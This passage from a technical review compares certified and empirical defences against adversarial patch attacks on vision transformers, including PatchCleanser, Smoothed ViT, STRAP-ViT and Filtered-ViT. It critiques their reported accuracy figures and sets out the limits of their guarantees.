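| Smoothed ViT-B | A 19-pixel strip | 69.3% | 38.3% | Recovery |
| Chen and colleagues, ViT-B | A 37-pixel strip | 78.6% | 41.7% | Recovery |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B/16 | All but one or two masked areas | 83.9% | 62.1% | Recovery |
| PatchCensor, ViT-B/16 | All but nine tokens | 81.8%, ignoring alarms | 67.1% or 69.4% | Detection |

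Strip voting works especially poorly on small objects because many strips miss them entirely. Huang and colleagues tested this by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 20 pixels a side and padding them back to full size. Certified accuracy fell from 51.9% to 1.0% for the original strip-voting method with a ResNet, and from 88.9% to 66.6% for PatchCensor. The two methods' guarantees differ, but the size of strip voting's drop shows how much it depends on the object filling the picture.

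### The certified defences in STRAP-ViT's comparison

Chattopadhyay and colleagues list three certified defences against 32-pixel patches in their comparison table, under the heading of robust accuracy: Smoothed ViT at 39%, the transformer by Chen's group at 41.7% and PatchCleanser at 62.1%. They list STRAP-ViT at 78.8% against a 40-pixel Brown patch and conclude that it outperforms the other defences under similar settings.

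The three lower figures are certified accuracies. The last two match the original papers exactly. The 39% appears in the text of the Smoothed ViT paper, but the paper's results table gives 38.3%.

PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound on its accuracy against any 32-pixel patch. STRAP-ViT's 78.8% was measured against one known attack, so it is only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy against the worst 40-pixel patch. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that STRAP-ViT is more robust.

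The larger patch in the STRAP-ViT test doesn't make up for this. PatchCleanser has a certified accuracy of 59.0% against patches covering 3% of the image, and the 40-pixel patch covers only slightly more, 3.2%. Against Brown's patch, PatchCleanser's accuracy could be anywhere between about 59% and its clean accuracy of nearly 84%, so it could do better or worse than STRAP-ViT.

The two defences' guarantees can't be compared either, because STRAP-ViT has no certified accuracy. Its accuracy in its own adaptive test may have been only 65.5% or 68.4%, which is much closer to PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower it further.

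### Filtered-ViT: smoothing with a median filter

In November 2025, Khanal and colleagues combined strip voting with a filter meant to weaken patches before the vote. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of the colours around it. Surrounding pixels get more weight if they are close to the centre, have a similar colour or receive high attention scores. The filter computes this median for windows of 3, 5 and 7 pixels a side and blends the results, giving more weight to the window whose pixels agree best.

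In the ImageNet test with four 1% LaVAN patches, Filtered-ViT scores 79.8% clean and 46.3% robust accuracy, against 63.3% and 31.2% for Smoothed ViT. The robust score resembles certified accuracy because it requires the correct class to lead by the $2\Delta$ margin from the smoothing proof, but the paper doesn't prove that this margin is still sufficient after filtering.

A filter with small windows would not by itself rule out a proof. A 7-pixel window extends three pixels from its centre, so a patch can change filtered pixels up to three pixels beyond its edge. A 32-pixel patch therefore acts like a 38-pixel one, which can touch 56 of the 19-pixel strips, so the required lead rises from 100 votes to 112.

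The attention scores are a bigger problem. If they come from a transformer that has seen the whole image, a patch in one corner can change the filter's weights in the opposite corner. Every strip could then change, so the proof no longer holds. Without the attention scores, the proof could be repaired for a single patch. In Khanal and colleagues' test of the filter's components, removing them lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%, so the loss might be modest.

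The paper defines $\Delta$ for one patch, and four patches would need a larger margin. A 1% patch is about 22 pixels wide and can touch 40 of the 19-pixel-wide strips, so four patches placed far apart can touch 160. The winning class would then need a lead of more than 320 votes, but there are only 224 votes in total, so no image could be certified against four such patches in arbitrary positions.

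The test placed the patches in the four corners, which are much easier to defend with vertical strips. The upper and lower patches share the same columns, and the strips wrap round from one side of the picture to the other, so all four patches together touch only 62 strips. If Filtered-ViT used strips of this kind, its result is weak evidence of how it would handle patches spread across the picture.

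The attack also doesn't appear to have targeted the filter. Khanal and colleagues describe optimising LaVAN patches against a classifier and then placing them on test images. They don't mention differentiating through the filter or the vote. An attacker could include the filter in the optimisation, since its weights, medians and blending all have usable gradients almost everywhere. The middle of each patch would be a good place to start, because a 7-pixel window there contains only pixels that the attacker controls.

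The results are hard to interpret for two other reasons. Reported clean accuracy falls from 85.1% in the test with one 1% patch to 67.5% in the test with one 4% patch, although clean images contain no patches. The reference given for the ECViT baseline is also to a general-purpose efficient transformer from 2025, not the certified model of the same name by Chen's group. The baseline scores 36.9% against one 1% patch, while Chen and colleagues certified 47.4%. The 46.3% figure is best read as a result against one fixed attack until someone repeats the test with an adaptive attack.

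### What the certificates leave out

The defender must choose a maximum patch size in advance, but the attacker may be able to print a larger sticker or place it closer to the camera. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of images against 64-pixel patches and 20.5% against 112-pixel patches, which are half as wide as the image. A defender who prepares for 64 pixels is also protected against smaller patches, but certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch then falls well below 62.1%.

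A patch's shape can matter more than its area. Vertical strips give the same guarantee against a 32-pixel square as against a band 32 pixels wide that runs from top to bottom and covers 14% of the picture, since both touch 50 strips. They give no guarantee against a horizontal line one pixel high, which covers less than 0.5% of the picture but touches every strip. A square sticker turned by 45 degrees fits inside an upright 32-pixel square only if its sides are at most about 22 pixels, which halves the area that the certificate covers.

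PatchCleanser can certify against several patch shapes if it uses more masks. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 68.2% against any square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area. Certified accuracy also fell when the patch was split, from 63.2% against one 2% square to 45.8% against two 1% squares.

The number of masked images rises quickly with the number of patches, because the masks have to cover every patch at once. The first round uses 36 masked images for one patch, but with the same set of masks it would need about 82,000 combinations for four. A second round would multiply that number, and the masks would often hide the object.

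Defending against even one patch with PatchCleanser takes far more computation than STRAP-ViT, whose detection step adds about 0.02% to a forward pass. PatchCleanser needs at least 36 passes with its default masks, and more than a thousand if the predictions for many masked copies disagree. *PatchCleanser* reports about 672 milliseconds per image at 62.2% certified accuracy. With far fewer masks, it takes 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy falls to 44.3%. *PatchCleanser* suggests checking only some frames of a video or running the masked copies in parallel on several processors.

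Certified accuracy is also an average over a labelled test set. PatchCleanser's certificate requires the correct label, so a user can't check whether it covers a new photograph. Strip voting lets the user check partially. If the leading class on a received image is more than 100 votes ahead, no 32-pixel patch can have changed the winner, because removing the patch would move at most 50 votes. The class may still be wrong, since the model also makes mistakes on clean images.
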